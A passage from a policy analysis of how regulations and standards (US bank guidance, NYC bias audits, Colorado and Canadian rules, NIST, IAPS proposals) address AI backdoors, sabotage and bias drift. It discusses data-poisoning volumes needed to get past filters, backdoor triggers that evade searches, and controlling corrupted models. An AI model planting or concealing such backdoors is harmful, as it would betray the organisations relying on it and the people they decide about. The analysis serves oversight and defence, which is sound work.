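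On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly replaced their guidance on models. The new document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents it replaced, which include the main guidance from 2011 and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

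The new guidance recommends that independent experts with enough standing to force changes examine a model throughout its life. It also recommends that banks validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. Both practices would help against all three risks, but the guidance has gaps:

- It does not cover generative AI or software agents, so it leaves out a bank's language-model analyst.
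- It does not cover simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. An exemption from fraud checks, which ranked second among the invented agency's exposed points, would probably fall outside it.
- It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so unfairness matters only if it costs money. Separate laws prohibit discrimination in lending.
- It sets no fixed interval for reviews, whereas the 2011 guidance called for one at least every year.

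### New York's bias audits and Colorado's repeal

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, a measure similar to the flag-rate gap for benefit claims. A poor result alone does not bar an employer from using the software, and the audit does not cover tampering.

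For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some use no such software and each employer judges for itself whether its software "substantially" helps. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published documents is complying.

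In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, which suggests that a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer.

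Colorado's 2024 act would have required an impact assessment when a system entered use, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. According to Liu, the new act, signed on 14 May 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, drops the assessments and the duty to manage risks. It relies on notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and human review.

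These rights can help someone who has received a wrong decision, but they are poorly suited to detecting drift. An honest claimant in group B can ask why an investigator called, but cannot tell that such calls have become more common for group B than for group A.

### Canada's rule for government systems

Canada's Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The department must also test the data for unintended bias and monitor outcomes on a schedule. Systems at higher levels need stronger safeguards, such as review by outside experts.

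If the invented agency were Canadian, it would have to measure its results without waiting for complaints. But the directive is a management rule, so a department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board and does not face a fine. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, which gives it some influence over how strict its duties will be.

### What the standards add

NIST publishes the main American technical guidance on AI, and most of it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to evaluate and document a system's security, resilience and fairness, and to monitor the system in use. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning describes backdoors and the known defences in much more detail, but it is a reference work and sets no requirements.

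NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has more force because federal agencies must use it to protect their information systems. Its controls include separation of duties, protection of logs and software integrity checks. Federal agencies therefore already have to take many of the measures that prevent sabotage, whether or not a system uses AI. None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for backdoors, and researchers have not yet found a detection method reliable enough to support one.

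| Instrument | Force | Backdoors | Sabotage | Bias drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Measures against poisoning where appropriate; no set test | Resilience to faults and to tampering by third parties | Examination of data for bias; lifelong monitoring with no set trigger |
| OMB memoranda | Binding on federal agencies | No specific search | General testing and monitoring | Impact assessment and monitoring; neutrality terms for language models |
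| US bank guidance | Not enforceable | Independent validation, which may help | Independent validation, which may help | Performance monitoring at intervals the bank chooses |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Binding on employers | Nothing | Nothing | Independent audit within the past year |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Notice, explanation and human review, but no group measurement |
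| Canada's directive | Binding on most federal departments | No specific search | General risk and security checks | Bias test before use; scheduled monitoring |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Evaluation of security | Evaluation of resilience | Evaluation of fairness; monitoring in use |

### Should audits follow the calendar or the market?

New York requires audits on a fixed schedule, while the EU requires reassessment when a system changes. Court settlements have used both approaches. Liu cites one that requires SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, to have a third party validate any new score before using it. Another required Meta to report to an independent reviewer every four months.

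Liu argues that both approaches fail to account for the market. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the measured bias against cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth while the assessed values stayed the same. A rule that requires an audit only after the system changes would not have triggered one. Liu proposes auditing once the prices of cheap and expensive homes start to grow at different rates.

The mechanism is convincing, though the size of that particular change is uncertain. A market trigger would also miss causes inside the organisation, such as the model change that accounted for more than half of the rise in the invented agency's flag-rate gap, and it would miss sabotage carried out while prices are steady.

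Somebody also has to choose what to measure. House prices are public and change visibly, but a benefits agency has no equivalent figure and would have to choose among unemployment, rents and the mix of applicants. If it chose its own trigger, it could pick one that is rarely met.

Fixed audit dates avoid that problem. Anyone can see when an annual audit is late, and the organisation cannot skip it by claiming that too little has changed. It can also book an auditor and set aside the money a year ahead, which matters most to small organisations that could not pay for three audits in a turbulent year. New York's experience also supports simple rules, because employers' discretion over whether the law applies has made it hard to enforce.

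The drawback of a yearly audit is delay. Suppose the invented agency's gap starts growing by 0.13 points a month, and the growth is equally likely to begin in any month of the audit year. Group B will have received about 820 extra flags on average by the time the auditor arrives, compared with about 270 when the cumulative-sum alarm sounds. An organisation that knows the audit date can also tidy up its figures just beforehand. The auditor can prevent this with little extra work by examining months chosen at random from the past year's records.

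Combining the two approaches would be better than replacing one with the other. A regulator could require a full audit every year, plus a short check within 60 days of a new model, a drift alarm or a specified movement in a public index. The regulator, not the organisation, should choose the index and the threshold. For the short check, an outside analyst could just recalculate the group figures from stored records, which would take days rather than weeks.

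### Four proposals to the American government

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not invest enough in model integrity on their own. They propose four government programmes, all for developers of frontier models, partly to spare smaller developers the cost. The programmes would therefore do more for the language model an agency uses as an analyst than for its scoring model.

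They first propose red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' networks, while private security firms would try to corrupt test copies of models. The firms would start with generous access to these copies and lose some each round, which would reveal how much protection is enough. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

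The precedent is a 1997 military exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in American networks. This idea is probably the most useful of the four, because nobody can state a detection rate without planting backdoors and counting how many the defenders find. However, separating the break-in from the corruption would leave untested whether the access that intruders actually gain is enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also admit that they don't know how to rehearse the poisoning of a model's earliest training data, which outsiders can reach most easily. Developers may also hesitate to let government teams into their networks after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

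The second proposal is for NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels, each defined by the resources of the attackers it should stop. The lowest would protect against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the middle against 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with several years and nearly $1 billion. An agency could then name a level in a contract instead of writing its own requirements.

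The standards would also include *attestation*, technical proof of which model version and standing instructions a customer is using. This would help customers who now have to rely on a network supplier's word, but the verified version could still contain a backdoor. A scale based on budgets is less suitable for scoring systems, because bribing one investigator may be enough to compromise them.

Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies could exchange reports of attacks. Banerjee and Aarne want a legal safe harbour for this, since competitors who share details of data poisoning might otherwise breach antitrust law. The centre would cost little and fill a gap, because few confirmed cases are public. But its members would not include insurers or benefits agencies, which are the most likely to see criminals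 manipulate a score for money, so those organisations would also need a way to submit reports.

The last proposal is for research programmes on detecting corrupted models, securing the computers that train them, and controlling models that might be corrupted. A calculation in the IAPS report shows why this research is needed. It assumes that a frontier model is trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text and no clean text. Without the filter, an attacker would have to supply 250 poisoned documents, which contain about 287,000 tokens. With it, the attacker would have to supply about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003% of the total.

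The figures depend on 250 documents being enough to work on a model hundreds of times larger than those tested, which nobody has established. Even so, better filters alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. The TrojAI programme's pessimism about large language models supports this view, so more research is a better use of public money than an early requirement to buy today's detectors. Banerjee and Aarne propose recruiting part-time programme managers who keep their main jobs, and borrowing researchers from AI companies. This would attract people who cannot leave their jobs, but the government would need firm rules against managers judging work that affects their own employers.

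### Publishing enough without helping attackers

Outside scrutiny requires published facts, some of which also help attackers. If an agency truthfully reported that it had searched for backdoor triggers that combine up to three fields, an auditor could tell how thorough the search was, but a fraud ring would also know that a four-field trigger would evade it.

Figures on bias usually reveal less, but not always. Suppose a fraud ring files 50 claims a month as members of group B and learns that the model catches 50% of frauds in group B and 40% in group A. If the ring could pass as group A undetected, it would collect on five more claims a month, worth £25,000 in total. Flag rates alone would help it less, because they do not show how many frauds the model misses. Claimants also cannot easily fake an age that the agency checks against official records. A patient ring could learn roughly the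 same catch rates from the results of its own claims.

The agency could therefore publish a quarterly report of each group's flag rate, the number of claims behind it, the dates of retrainings and audits, and the number of past decisions it has corrected. It could also publish each model's hash when it installs the model. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, but an auditor can use it a year later to confirm that she has the right file. The features, the threshold, the list of triggers tested and the rule for selecting random checks should go only to people with a duty to keep them secret.

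The EU's Omnibus law lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documents about a system through its supervising authority, if they need them for their work. The public then has to trust those bodies, as it has to trust the IMA's judgement of the unpublished evidence on DWP's model.

Secrecy about security tests is harder to resolve. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the red-team results to keep adversaries from using them, and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. An agency that rents one of the tested models would not learn whether its supplier had failed. The government could warn affected customers confidentially at once, then publish the supplier's name and the type of weakness after a fixed period for repairs. The deadline matters because a supplier with an unrepaired weakness can always cite security as a reason for more time.
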